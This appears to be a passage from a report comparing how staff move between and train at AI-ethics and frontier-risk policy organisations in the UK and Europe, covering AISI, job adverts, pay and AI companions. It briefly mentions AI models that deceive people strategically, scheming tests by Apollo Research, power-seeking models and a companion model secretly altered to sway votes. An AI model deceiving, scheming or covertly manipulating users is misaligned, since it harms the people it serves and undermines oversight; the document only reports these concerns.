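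Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told journalists he was "deeply concerned" by the explicit exclusion of bias (LBC, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He argued that the government had promised to address a range of harms through AISI, and that it was now unclear whether it had any other plan for them. He told Fortune (2025) that harms from bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy were well established, and that the government no longer appeared to see bias and discrimination as a priority.

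Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an institute. He added that DSIT was still dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance, which checks whether organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly.

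He also denied that much had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, likewise said in the press release that the focus had been on security from the start.

The institute's first mission gives Kyle some support. Under Rishi Sunak, the UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the aim was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which already sounds closer to extreme risks than to discrimination. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted the institute to promote the use of AI, had a different complaint from Birtwistle's. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, she accused the government of "doubling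 down" on what she considered an already narrow focus. Still, the press release excludes bias, which the original mission did not. Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" is hard to reconcile with Birtwistle's account of what the government had promised.

The renaming's effect on careers depends on whom AISI hired afterwards, and no figures on that seem to be public. AISI did continue its research on society. The post that set out the four subjects came five months after the renaming, and in June 2026 the institute still listed Societal Resilience and Human Influence, which covers manipulation, among its research areas. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, includes research on societal resilience. Strait also worked at AISI after the renaming, though he may have accepted the job before it.

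So joining AISI probably became harder for people who study discrimination, and much less so for those who study fraud, manipulation or emotional dependence. The new name could also have put off applicants whom AISI would have wanted to hire. A researcher who thinks bias is the central problem may not want to work for an institute that has publicly excluded it, or with the Ministry of Defence as a partner, though nobody appears to have asked such researchers.

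### Universities

In the earlier count, universities supplied far fewer staff than government. But a university can let someone work on both kinds of harm without changing jobs, as Jess Whittlestone did.

Whittlestone was the lead author of a 2019 research roadmap on the ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data and AI. The Nuffield Foundation, which had set up the Ada Lovelace Institute the year before, funded it. The roadmap deals with conflicts between values, such as the one between accurate decisions and fair treatment, so it belongs to AI ethics. At Cambridge, she worked for both the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and CSER, and was deputy director of a joint programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility. She joined CLTR as head of AI policy in March 2022.

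Her later work has a different emphasis. GovAI's page on Jess Whittlestone features papers on regulating frontier AI and on testing models for extreme risks, and its page on Jade Leung features the same two. When CLTR announced Whittlestone's appointment, it praised her knowledge of AI's long-term impacts and her experience of turning research into policy recommendations. She had also advised the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. CLTR evidently did not hold the ethics work against her, but its announcement doesn't mention the roadmap, and there is no sign that it hired her for that work.

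Whittlestone had a grant from Nuffield, not a job at the institute Nuffield founded, and she was already working at a centre for existential risk, so she did not make an indirect move. Her record is better evidence that one person could do both kinds of research than that people move between the two groups.

Charlotte Stix made a similar change of subject by another route. She coordinated the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and later took charge of AI governance at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for scheming. (Summerfield and colleagues quote one of Apollo's papers as an example of the research they criticise.) The guidelines cover fairness and privacy as well as technical safety, but Stix worked on them for a public body rather than a harms-focused non-profit, so her move does not count as an indirect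 one either.

Both women did this ethics work around 2019, four years before the dispute over the pause letter. It may have been easier then to work on fairness one year and extreme risks the next without seeming to change sides. Two careers are too few to establish that, and people who made the same move after 2023 may not yet hold posts senior enough to be noticed.

### Fellowships

Jones, a fellow at GovAI in the summer of 2022, is the only person on record who took a fellowship at a frontier-risk organisation while his main career was in a harms-focused one. He had researched online disinformation, advertising and the Online Safety Bill at the think tank Demos. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch has much the same background. Jones's early pieces for the Ada Lovelace Institute include one on the NHS COVID-19 app and one on the algorithm that graded A-level students in 2020.

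After his summer fellowship at GovAI, he continued at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a harms-focused organisation, where he worked on foundation models and ways to evaluate them. The fellowship may not explain the new subject, because ChatGPT came out that November and many policy researchers who had not done a fellowship also turned to foundation models.

Richard Moulange, Alejandro Tlaie and Bernardi all used fellowships to enter or advance in work on frontier risk, but none had come from a harms-focused employer. Bernardi planned to use his time at IAPS to study how governments could help society adapt to advanced AI, which is close to what AISI calls societal resilience. No one is known to have left a frontier-risk organisation for a fellowship at AlgorithmWatch or the Ada Lovelace Institute.

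Fellows can return to their original group afterwards without having to explain why they switched sides. If hostility were the main obstacle to exchange, fellowships should avoid some of it, and there should be more cases like Jones's. Such cases may exist but be missing from biographies.

### Where do people go after government?

Both kinds of organisation recruit from the British government. Before he joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, Birtwistle led work on regulation at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and wrote its *AI Barometer*, according to *Michael Birtwistle* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Nuala Polo, the institute's lead on UK policy, was previously DSIT's AI assurance lead and represented the UK in an OECD working party on AI governance, according to the IAPP's *Nuala Polo*.

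Theo Bearman also left DSIT, but went to IAPS, where he researches frontier security. Just Security's *Theo Bearman* describes his government work as policy on AI security, strategic advantage and computing infrastructure. John Lidiard, a former civil servant who supported AISI's misuse evaluations, is now a research scholar at GovAI, according to GovAI's *John Lidiard*. Peter Wallich went from AISI to the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

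| Person | Earlier work | Government work | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Strait | Ada Lovelace Institute | AISI | None on record |
| Jade Leung | GovAI, OpenAI | AISI | None on record |
| Jamie Bernardi | BlueDot Impact, fellowships at GovAI and IAPS | AISI, as a contributor to its 2025 report | None on record |
| Michael Birtwistle | Law Society, NCVO | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Ada Lovelace Institute |
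| Nuala Polo | Not on record | DSIT, AI assurance | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Theo Bearman | HSBC, Accenture | DSIT, AI security and computing | IAPS |
| John Lidiard | Not on record | Digital policy, AISI evaluations | GovAI |
| Peter Wallich | Not on record | AISI | Constellation Institute |

AISI has hired people from both groups, but nobody in the table has yet moved from one group to the other. The three who came from either group have no later employer on record, and none of the five who left government for a non-profit is known to have worked for the opposite group before.

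The people who left government also moved to organisations working on similar subjects. Polo worked on AI assurance, which includes part of the work on bias according to Kyle's letter, and went to a harms-focused organisation. Bearman, Lidiard and Wallich came from security policy or AISI and went to organisations concerned with advanced AI. The British government may therefore keep the two subjects in separate teams, whose staff are likely to leave for different employers. Four careers are too few to confirm this, but it would explain how government could hire from both groups, and supply staff to both, without mixing them much.

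Even without such sorting, indirect moves would be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people who leave a government institute had come from a harms-focused organisation, and that one in ten of all leavers join a frontier-risk one. If the second step doesn't depend on the first, only one leaver in a hundred moves from a harms-focused organisation to a frontier-risk one through the institute. The share is lower if people tend to return to the kind of work they did before. A large institute could still produce more crossings than a small charity's direct hiring, but only after many people had left.

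AISI has existed only since November 2023. Strait's last listed report for the Ada Lovelace Institute dates from October 2024, so he probably left the institute no more than two years ago. If he returned to a harms-focused charity, this would not count as an indirect move under the definitions used here, although he would bring experience of a frontier AI institute that few people in such charities have.

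## What do junior staff learn in each kind of organisation?

Junior staff in both kinds of organisation seem to learn mostly the same skills: reading draft laws, interviewing people, running workshops and writing briefings for officials. They differ more in where they learn to look for evidence. Harms-focused organisations tend to start with people who use an AI system or are affected by its results, while frontier-risk organisations tend to start with experts, company documents and estimates of events that have not happened.

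None of the four organisations seems to publish a training plan. The best evidence is therefore descriptions of the work in job adverts and project accounts, assuming newcomers learn by helping with it. Most of the adverts are for experienced people, so we can only guess how much of the work a junior employee does in the first year.

### A public deliberation at the Ada Lovelace Institute

In a public deliberation, members of the public learn about a subject, discuss it over several sessions and give their views to researchers, who pass them on to policymakers. The method suits the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose founding principle is that decisions about AI are not legitimate without the views of the people it affects most. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes one deliberation from start to finish, beginning with the question "What does public good mean to diverse publics when it comes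 to AI?"

The institute recruited six "community researchers", two each in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, who were already active in local schools, churches or campaigns. They met the institute's staff for two hours a week over eight weeks and planned everything together, from recruitment to catering. Ninety-four people applied for about 45 places. The institute had meant to select the participants itself, for fairness, but the two sides chose together because the community researchers knew about local relationships that could make a group difficult or even unsafe.

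Forty-seven people attended a workshop in late November 2024, three online sessions about AI, and a final workshop in mid-December. The researchers asked about the public good first and AI later, to avoid framing the discussion around AI. Participants could also keep a diary, record audio notes or give an interview, and over a third did.

All of this counted as evidence, along with the researchers' notes on how the conversations went. The community researchers helped interpret it, first for their own area and then across all three. In March 2025, participants tested the draft findings in a 90-minute online workshop and asked for more about AI's environmental effects. The published report quotes them at length and sets out four expectations. AI should be fair and centred on people, care for human and community needs, take account of future generations, and be used only where it is necessary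 and effective.

O'Keeffe does not claim that the participants represent the country. The team struggled to recruit men from poorer backgrounds, most participants were between 25 and 54, and some people's views are more prominent in the findings than others'. A deliberation like this can uncover people's reasons for a view, but not how many others share it. To measure that, the institute runs a national survey with the Alan Turing Institute.

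Many participants raised extreme risk by mentioning news stories about OpenAI's o1 model and its potential to deceive people strategically, although none of the four expectations deals with this.

### A study of AI in social work

British councils are adopting AI tools that record a social worker's conversations and turn them into official notes. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, claimed that such tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* examines why councils adopt the tools and how they define success, how social workers use the tools, whether the tools have changed the way social workers work, how councils evaluate them, and what principles should guide an evaluation.

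Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the study in a webinar for CELCIS, a Scottish centre for the care and protection of children. According to CELCIS's transcript, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, he and his colleagues held 39 interviews, most of them with social workers who had used the tools and the rest with council managers and technical experts.

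Some social workers had cut the time they spent on documents by half, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Several could work normal hours for the first time in years. But one tool had added symptoms of suicidal thinking to a record, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage. Some people spent two minutes reading the text, while others checked it line by line and saved no time.

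No interviewee reported errors remaining in their own records, but some thought they had seen AI errors in colleagues' records. If everyone checked as well as they believed, there would be few such errors to see. The interviews are therefore good evidence that mistakes occur and that some get past the checks, but they can't reliably show how often. A junior researcher on a study like this would have to learn to report these accounts without using them to estimate an error rate.

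Bruff and his colleagues recommended longer government pilots that measure more than efficiency, common guidance for social workers, and a national centre to collect evidence on AI in public services. They also wanted councils to enter their tools in the government's public register of algorithms.

The study came out in February 2026 and reached several professions. Imogen Parker of the institute called for robust regulation, testing and guidance in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), written for officials on the Global Government Forum website. Lottie Winson's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* covered the study for local government lawyers, and the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* pointed out its relevance to probation officers.

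Judging by Bruff's account, the interviews did not include the people the records describe. That is a surprising gap, given the Ada Lovelace Institute's founding principle. Jed Meers of the University of York, who spoke at the same webinar, had partly filled it with an experiment on carers in England.

Meers gave each carer one of three versions of a story about a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third used the same tool but did not mention a check. Carers rated the third version much worse than the others on almost every measure. They rated the checked AI summary above handwritten notes for transparency, but below them for privacy and for treating the client as a person. Because Meers assigned the versions at random, the type of carer is unlikely to explain these differences.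 But an experiment can only test what its designers thought to include, and it took interviews to find the invented suicidal thoughts.

### An audit at AlgorithmWatch

Interviews can uncover only problems that somebody has noticed. A woman who never sees a job advert because a social network showed it mostly to men has nothing to report. An audit can find such cases because the auditor gives the system chosen inputs from outside and compares the outputs.

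As an invented example, suppose AlgorithmWatch suspects a network of showing adverts for warehouse jobs mostly to men. An auditor could buy two adverts with the same budget, dates and area, one for a warehouse job and one for an office job, and ask the network to show both to everyone. If men made up 80% of the audience for the first advert and 45% for the second, the advertiser's instructions could not explain the difference. The network's software might have predicted who would click, or other advertisers might have bid more for women's attention that week, so the auditor would repeat the test at other times and with different pictures.

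Next, the auditor would ask the company for its explanation, as a journalist would, and publish the method and figures with the story. AlgorithmWatch has separate heads of journalism and technical research, so a newcomer there could plausibly learn both skills.

A newcomer would probably also learn to campaign. The posts in AlgorithmWatch's *JobAlert* include an editor, a senior campaign manager, a social media manager and a policy and advocacy manager. AlgorithmWatch's *Jobs* invites applicants to help protect fundamental rights and strengthen the common good. Given that purpose, an audit there presumably has to identify whose rights the system infringes and which authority should act.

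### A policy proposal at CLTR

*AI Policy Manager / Senior AI Policy Manager*, a job advert from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), divides the role into about 60% policy development, 25% contact with government and 15% internal teamwork, such as strategic planning and projects shared between units. The advert uses the AI Security Institute's new name, so it dates from February 2025 or later. Staff choose a policy area, plan a short project, interview experts, hold workshops, review the literature and write recommendations, which they then present to officials. CLTR also gives staff an annual learning budget and up to five days of paid time for learning.

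One of the unit's focus areas is preparing for AI incidents and responding to them. A proposal on incident reporting, meaning a system through which companies or public bodies tell an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, would probably go through these steps:

1. Find the gap. Which failures would no British regulator hear about under current law?
2. Ask people who would have to run or use the system, such as regulators, officials and AI developers, and people from industries that already report accidents.
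3. Compare past AI incidents with the existing rules, and work out which ones a new duty would have caught.
4. Write a short paper that tells a named department what to do, then meet its officials and adapt the proposal to what they can realistically deliver.

This is a reconstruction from the tasks in the advert, not an account of how CLTR developed any particular proposal. The last step differs most from the deliberation in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. CLTR's staff learn to ask what a department could adopt, and spend a quarter of their time building the relationships that make adoption likely. O'Keeffe's team spent months finding out what people wanted before it reported anything to a department.

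The false record of suicidal thoughts was a serious error in one person's file, and a social worker corrected it. It would be an awkward case for a reporting system because a threshold based on deaths or national security would exclude it, although hundreds of similar errors might point to a fault in a model that many public services use. Someone trained at the Ada Lovelace Institute would probably want a lower threshold than someone trained at CLTR, but both could see why the threshold matters.

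### Ratings and risk models at SaferAI

SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks by using their published plans to judge whether they are credibly prepared for catastrophic risks. Most of the skill is in writing criteria that two raters would apply in the same way.

No single company scored above 34%, but a combination of the companies' best practices would have scored 51%. This can happen when companies do well on different criteria. In an invented example with two equally weighted criteria, one company scores 60% and 10%, and another scores 20% and 50%. Both average 35%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 55%. The real gap means that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, although the best existing practice was still only about half of what the raters wanted.

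A rating like this measures what companies have written down. A company could ignore the excellent plan it published, or manage risks well without publishing much about them. An AlgorithmWatch auditor would want to test what the company does, which is much harder when the feared event is rare or has never happened.

Analysts model the risk of such events by splitting each event into steps and putting a number on each step. In a made-up example, criminals attempt 200 cyber-attacks of some type each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs £1 million, so the expected loss is £10 million a year. If help from an AI model raised the success rate to 8%, the expected loss would rise by £6 million to £16 million a year.

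The hard part is estimating the 8%. An analyst might show experts the AI model's scores on hacking tests and ask what they imply for a real attacker. If the experts' answers ranged from 6% to 15%, the extra loss would be between £2 million and £20 million. A newcomer learns to report that whole range and identify which step causes most of it. A critic from AI ethics might object that the arithmetic makes guesses look precise. The best reply is probably that officials have to guess anyway, and a risk model at least lets them see which steps are guesses.

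SaferAI also writes technical standards. Its *Head of Policy* advert, apparently from 2024, mentions its work in JTC 21, the European committee that drafts technical specifications for the AI Act. SaferAI's senior adviser at the time, Cornelia Kutterer, had been Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs. Junior staff could thus learn how large companies and standards committees work from people who have worked in them.

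### Before the first job

Many people enter AI safety through introductory courses. BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals, which Jamie Bernardi designed, is the best known. EffiSciences offers training in France, and ML4Good runs short residential camps with more programming. Such courses typically cover how developers train large models, why a model might pursue goals nobody intended, and which technical or legal measures could prevent that.

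Harms-focused organisations seem to have no single course with the same role. The closest documented counterpart is three online sessions that We and AI, a non-profit that teaches critical thinking about AI, helped to design for O'Keeffe's deliberation. The sessions taught the deliberation's 47 participants rather than future employees, so they only show what a harms-focused organisation thinks a beginner should know.

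The first session covered what AI is, including the labour and infrastructure behind it. In the second, participants sorted pictures of faces by emotion to build a simple predictive model, and looked for bias in systems that generate text or images. The third covered who is left out of AI design and included a role-play about trade-offs and unintended consequences. All three sessions taught that AI isn't artificial, isn't like a human, isn't always right and isn't neutral.

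People in AI safety would agree with much of this, but they would probably object to part of the second idea. The sessions explained it by contrasting AI built for specific tasks with the human ability to apply knowledge to new situations. Concern about frontier AI begins with models that perform many tasks, including some their developers did not plan for. The two groups would also misunderstand each other's vocabulary. The third session had a part on "AI safety measures", which covered ownership models and regulation in the EU, the UK and the US. A graduate of an AI safety course would expect it to cover ways of testing and controlling an AI model.

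The two groups' preparation may also leave different gaps. A graduate of BlueDot's course has learned a common vocabulary and a list of risks, but may have no experience of a council or a court. Many of AlgorithmWatch's recruits come from journalism, government or campaigning, so they may know institutions well but have to learn the technology on the job. This is a guess based on biographies and one syllabus, and there must be many exceptions.

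### The work both sides share

The job adverts overlap considerably. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Head of EU and Global AI Governance* (2025) divides the job into strategy and external relations (40%), policy research and its oversight (40%), and management (20%). The postholder follows new legislation, answers consultations, briefs colleagues, runs workshops and builds relationships with officials. Apart from its references to extreme risks, much of CLTR's advert could describe the same job with less management.

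A job advert from outside the four organisations suggests that these tasks are standard in the wider sector. In 2026 the European think tank interface advertised for a policy researcher to analyse EU laws on online platforms and draft publications about them.

Harms-focused researchers also do plenty of work that involves no affected people. For a study of how councils buy AI, Anna Studman and her colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute analysed 16 guidance, legislation and policy documents from 2010 to 2024. They found no clear, complete or consistent account of how to buy AI in the public interest, according to UKAuthority's *Local authorities need better guidance in procuring AI*. Someone who had spent a year comparing safety frameworks at SaferAI could have joined that project with little retraining.

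The two sides have also used these skills together. SaferAI's advert mentions a Brussels workshop that it hosted with the Ada Lovelace Institute and Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser. More than 50 people attended, and the hosts built a coalition to secure civil society a role in drafting the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models.

### Where the training differs

| | Harms-focused organisations | Frontier-risk organisations | Basis |
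|---|---|---|---|
| Starting question | What is this system doing to people, and what do they want from it? | What could go wrong on a very large scale, and what would prevent it? | Stated in projects and adverts |
| Evidence trusted | Accounts from users and affected people, tests of systems in use, official documents | Expert judgement, company documents, tests of models, numerical estimates | Partly inferred, with much overlap |
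| Audience | Councils, regulators, legislators, the press, affected communities | Government departments, AISI, standards bodies, AI companies | Mostly stated |
| Time horizon | Mainly systems already in use | Mainly the coming years, with some present misuse | Mostly stated |
| Companies and the state | Either can cause harm, and people need protection from both | Companies create the main risk, and the state must make them control it | Mostly inferred |

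The two kinds of organisation differ less in time horizon than their reputations suggest. CLTR's advert includes election manipulation and the use of AI in defence and critical infrastructure, none of which depends on a future breakthrough. O'Keeffe's participants wanted policy to consider children and future generations. But only CLTR asks for experience in preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.

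Both kinds of organisation use interviews as evidence, but they choose different people to interview. Bruff's team wanted to hear from social workers because only they knew what the tool did in families' homes. CLTR's advert mentions experts, who can judge what a technology might do before anyone has used it. A junior researcher who learns only one of these approaches may dismiss the other side's evidence, seeing social workers' accounts as a few stories from people who happened to volunteer, or experts' judgements as a few opinions from people who happen to agree.

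An organisation's view of the state is the hardest of the five to establish from documents. O'Keeffe mentions harm done by the Dutch government, which used an algorithm that discriminated against people in its search for benefit fraud. CLTR's mission is to help governments manage extreme risks, and its staff spend much of their time with officials. That suggests more trust in the state, but the Ada Lovelace Institute also advises ministries. An organisation may work closely with a government out of trust, or only because nobody else can pass the law it wants.

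### AI companions as a harm to users

AI companions are a useful test of these differences because both sides have reason to study them. In "Friends for sale", which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in January 2025, Bernardi describes them as digital personas that provide emotional support, show empathy and ask users personal questions. In his opening, reposted in Hoocup's *Related Articles*, he gives user numbers of over 150 million for Snapchat's My AI, an estimated 25 million for Replika and 660 million for Xiaoice. The institute introduces the article by asking about the long-term effects on individuals and society, which covers both of the readings that follow.

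An analyst trained at a harms-focused organisation would probably begin with the individual user, such as a lonely teenager who talks to a companion app every night. The analyst would ask how many such users there are, what the app does to keep them talking, and what happens to them.

AIBM (2025), an American institute that studies boys and men, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which just over half of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month, and 13% used them daily. One in five spent at least as much time with them as with human friends. AIBM also reports that about a third of men aged 18 to 30 had tried a romantic companion.

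These figures cover only use. To find harm, an analyst would examine the product and talk to users. In *Me, myself and AI*, a study of young people in the UK, Muldoon and Mullally (2025) combined a survey with monitoring of the apps and classified the risks. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that such apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a product, pointing to human-like avatars, adjustable personalities and the ability to adapt to each user. If they are right, responsibility lies largely with the company that chose those features rather than with the teenager who cannot stop using the app.

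MIT Media Lab's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* describes research by MIT and OpenAI on millions of ChatGPT messages. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier. Heavy use might cause loneliness, or lonely people might use ChatGPT more. To investigate this, an analyst could follow the same users for a year, or ask a randomly chosen half of them to cut down.

The audience would be regulators with existing powers. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Ireland presented its work on companions to the Irish data protection and media regulators and submitted it to the EU's consultation on a proposed Digital Fairness Act. It also held discussions with the Ada Lovelace Institute.

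### AI companions as a source of influence and dependence

An analyst at a frontier-risk organisation would be more likely to start with the company that controls the companion. The company can change the behaviour of every copy at once, so it can influence many more people than a human friend can. An intruder who gained control of its systems could do the same. BBC Science Focus' *An AI friend will always be on your side* warns that the people behind a companion could program it to support a political candidate secretly, sell products or sow discord. CLTR's advert lists the use of AI to manipulate elections as an extreme risk.

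Suppose an AI companion has 150 million users and a hidden change to the model alters the vote of one in a thousand. That is 150,000 votes, enough to decide a close election if they are in the right places. A survey of 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of including no affected users (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and any it did include might not know that the change had altered their vote. Interviews, the strongest method in the study of social work, would be nearly useless. The analyst would need experiments on how far a trusted companion can shift opinions, and a way for outsiders to detect a change in the model.

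The user numbers need more care in this reading because everything is multiplied by them. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) compares the Ada Lovelace Institute's figure for My AI with Snapchat's total of about 850 million users, so roughly 18% use the companion. Somebody who tried it once may count the same as somebody who confides in it daily. The MIT Media Lab article gives Character.AI 20 million monthly active users, who could represent more influence than a larger number of registered accounts.

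Dependence on AI companions can also be a large-scale risk without manipulation. MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* calls their spread a giant real-world experiment with uncertain effects on individuals and society. In *AI companions*, Demanuele and Arai expect problems like those of social media, including addiction and damage to social cohesion, but faster and in a more intimate form. AISI's Societal Resilience team chose emotional dependence as one of its first subjects. An analyst might ask what would happen if millions of people lost their companion on the same day, or if a company could threaten a government with withdrawing its companions.

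| Subject | Facts for the study of harm to users | Facts for the study of large-scale risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Age, loneliness, hours of use, money spent | Total active users, share of the population, number of companies that serve them |
| Product | Features that discourage people from leaving, sexual content shown to minors | Who can change the model, how fast, and whether outsiders would notice |
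| Effects | Interviews, complaints, changes in the same users over time | Experiments on persuasion, effects of a sudden shutdown |
| Law | Consumer, data protection and child safety rules | Election law, security duties, powers to monitor companies |

### Where would the recommendations meet?

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that the two readings can fit in one study. It examines harm to users, to their relationships with other people and to society, and ends with design recommendations. Both analysts could support limits on features that make a companion hard to leave, because fewer dependent users would mean less suffering and less influence for whoever controls the companion. Both would also want companies to give independent researchers usage data. These are inferences from the two sets of questions, since no pair of analysts from the four organisations seems to have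 done this exercise.

Telling users that a chatbot is artificial is an obvious recommendation for both analysts, but a weak one here. In a survey by the AI Security Institute, 68% of respondents agreed that a customer service chatbot should make clear whether it was human or artificial, and 16% disagreed, but Replika users already know that Replika is artificial. It would be more useful to tell them who controls the companion, who pays for its recommendations and when the company has changed the model. The first analyst would want this so that users can protect themselves, and the second so that outsiders can detect manipulation.

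The two analysts would start to disagree over what counts as a solution. Suppose a company removed every addictive feature, barred children and answered all complaints, but could still change 150 million companions overnight without telling anyone. The first analyst might consider the matter settled, while the second would think the main problem remained. If the company instead submitted every model change to an independent security check but went on selling affection to lonely 15-year-olds, their judgements would be reversed.

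## What makes a move easy or hard?

Either analyst could apply for the other's job despite disagreeing about what counts as a solution. Recent adverts mostly require experience that people on the other side have, and pay differs less than it first appears to. Recruitment networks and personal conviction look like bigger obstacles, although the evidence for both is indirect. Vacancies are also so scarce that moves would be rare even without other obstacles.

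### Which experience do employers require?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy Researcher (UK Public Policy)* (2025) is a job description for an early-career post. The essential criteria include research experience, some policy research or legal analysis, and knowledge of British policymaking. Experience of writing for a general audience or planning research is only desirable. A junior policy officer at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) would probably meet most of these criteria. The institute also wants a "demonstrable interest" in AI and data ethics, but doesn't require applicants to have worked on them.

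The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants candidates for its AI policy manager post to have experience of research, policy or advocacy in AI or a closely related field. Experience in one of its focus areas, such as frontier AI regulation or incident response, is a bonus. It encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. Someone who had worked on the AI Act at the Ada Lovelace Institute would be a reasonable candidate.

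SaferAI required even less knowledge of the subject from its head of policy. It required policy experience at French, EU or international level and skill in dealing with policymakers, but listed good knowledge of AI governance only as "nice to have". This fits its choice of Chloé Touzet, who came from the OECD.

Technical posts are harder to move into. SaferAI's *Research Scientist* post requires a significant research background in AI or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SaferAI needs this expertise because it won a European Commission tender to model such risks. Most policy staff at AlgorithmWatch would not qualify, and neither would many people who work on AI policy at frontier-risk organisations.

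In 2025, AlgorithmWatch in Berlin advertised for a senior advocacy manager on AI and climate. Applicants needed several years in advocacy, government, parliament, public policy, campaigning or communication, but only "some familiarity" with debates about AI and climate justice. They also had to write persuasively in German and English. SaferAI in Paris required its head of policy to speak French. Language requirements may therefore prevent more moves between Berlin and Paris than requirements for knowledge of AI.

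The Ada Lovelace Institute and CLTR have no such barrier between them. Both work in English from central London, and both let staff work from home for part of the week. Among the four organisations, direct moves would be most likely between these two.

### Must applicants hold a particular view of AI risk?

CLTR comes closest to requiring a particular view of AI risk. It looks for "strong motivation to reduce extreme AI risks" and alignment with its mission. But its definition of those risks includes election manipulation and AI failures in critical infrastructure, as well as power-seeking models. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control could therefore apply honestly, though someone who considers the whole subject a distraction could not.

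The harms-focused organisations also ask about values. In 2023, AlgorithmWatch advertised for a policy and advocacy manager who identified with its mission to protect human rights and the common good. For its Brussels post, the Ada Lovelace Institute required a commitment to "addressing structural inequalities and injustice" and the ability to speak in a non-partisan voice. Many people at CLTR could agree to all of this.

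AlgorithmWatch's climate advert makes a stronger claim about AI, calling it "a growing threat to a livable planet". Someone from AI safety might agree that AI threatens the planet, but for a different reason. The two SaferAI adverts list no beliefs among their requirements, though both describe the organisation as mission-driven.

None of these adverts includes a question about how likely a catastrophe is or when very capable AI will arrive. They require commitment to a purpose, which leaves much to the interviewers' judgement. A candidate who has written articles mocking fears of extinction would still have to explain them at CLTR.

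Some selection methods could help outsiders. According to the public advert *Policy Researcher*, applicants for the Ada Lovelace Institute's early-career post must answer set questions on a platform meant to reduce cognitive bias, although they also upload a CV. SaferAI gives research candidates a paid test and then a three-day paid trial with the team. A trial lets someone with an unusual background show what they can do, but a candidate with a full-time job must find three free days.

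### Pay

Salaries in London need to be compared between jobs of similar seniority. CLTR's range for an AI policy manager starts at £65,388, which is 57% above the £41,767 starting salary of an Ada Lovelace Institute policy researcher. But the Ada Lovelace Institute post is for someone early in their career, while the CLTR post is for someone who can build relationships with officials and run projects independently.

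A fairer match is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public Services Research Lead* (2025), who leads a programme of work and starts at £57,450. That reduces the gap to 14%. The Ada Lovelace Institute also contributes up to 11% of salary to pensions, while CLTR contributes up to 7%. With the maximum contributions included, CLTR's minimum is about 10% higher. CLTR also gives staff £5,000 a year before tax for wellbeing, which raises the difference to about 18%.

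Senior salaries are harder to compare. The Ada Lovelace Institute offered at least £76,832 in 2025 for an *Associate Director, Emerging Technology and Industry Practice*, who would manage four to eight researchers. CLTR could pay up to £93,723 for a senior policy manager with no team to run. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute lists only starting salaries, which are negotiable, and would consider a supplement for the associate director.

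| Post | Level | Annual pay | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, policy researcher, London | Early career | From £41,767 | Two years |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, public services research lead, London | Middle | From £57,450 | Two years |
| CLTR, AI policy manager or senior manager, London | Middle to senior | £65,388–93,723 | Not stated |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, associate director, London | Senior | From £76,832 | Permanent |
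| AlgorithmWatch, senior advocacy manager, Berlin | Middle to senior | €48,816–52,500 for 35 hours a week | Two years at first |
| SaferAI, head of policy, France | Senior | €50,000–65,000 | Not stated |
| SaferAI, research scientist, outside the US | Specialist | $65,000–80,000 | Not stated |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, head of EU and global AI governance, Brussels | Senior | From €75,000 | Two years |

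The AlgorithmWatch figures are the monthly salary in its advert multiplied by twelve. The adverts date from about 2024 to 2026, so inflation explains a little of the difference between some of the salaries.

In continental Europe, frontier-risk organisations don't clearly pay more than AI ethics ones. The minimum salary for the Ada Lovelace Institute's Brussels post was €10,000 above the maximum SaferAI offered its head of policy. AlgorithmWatch's range for a senior manager mostly falls within SaferAI's range for its head of policy, even though the SaferAI job is more senior. An AlgorithmWatch employee who wanted a large pay rise would have little reason to move to SaferAI.

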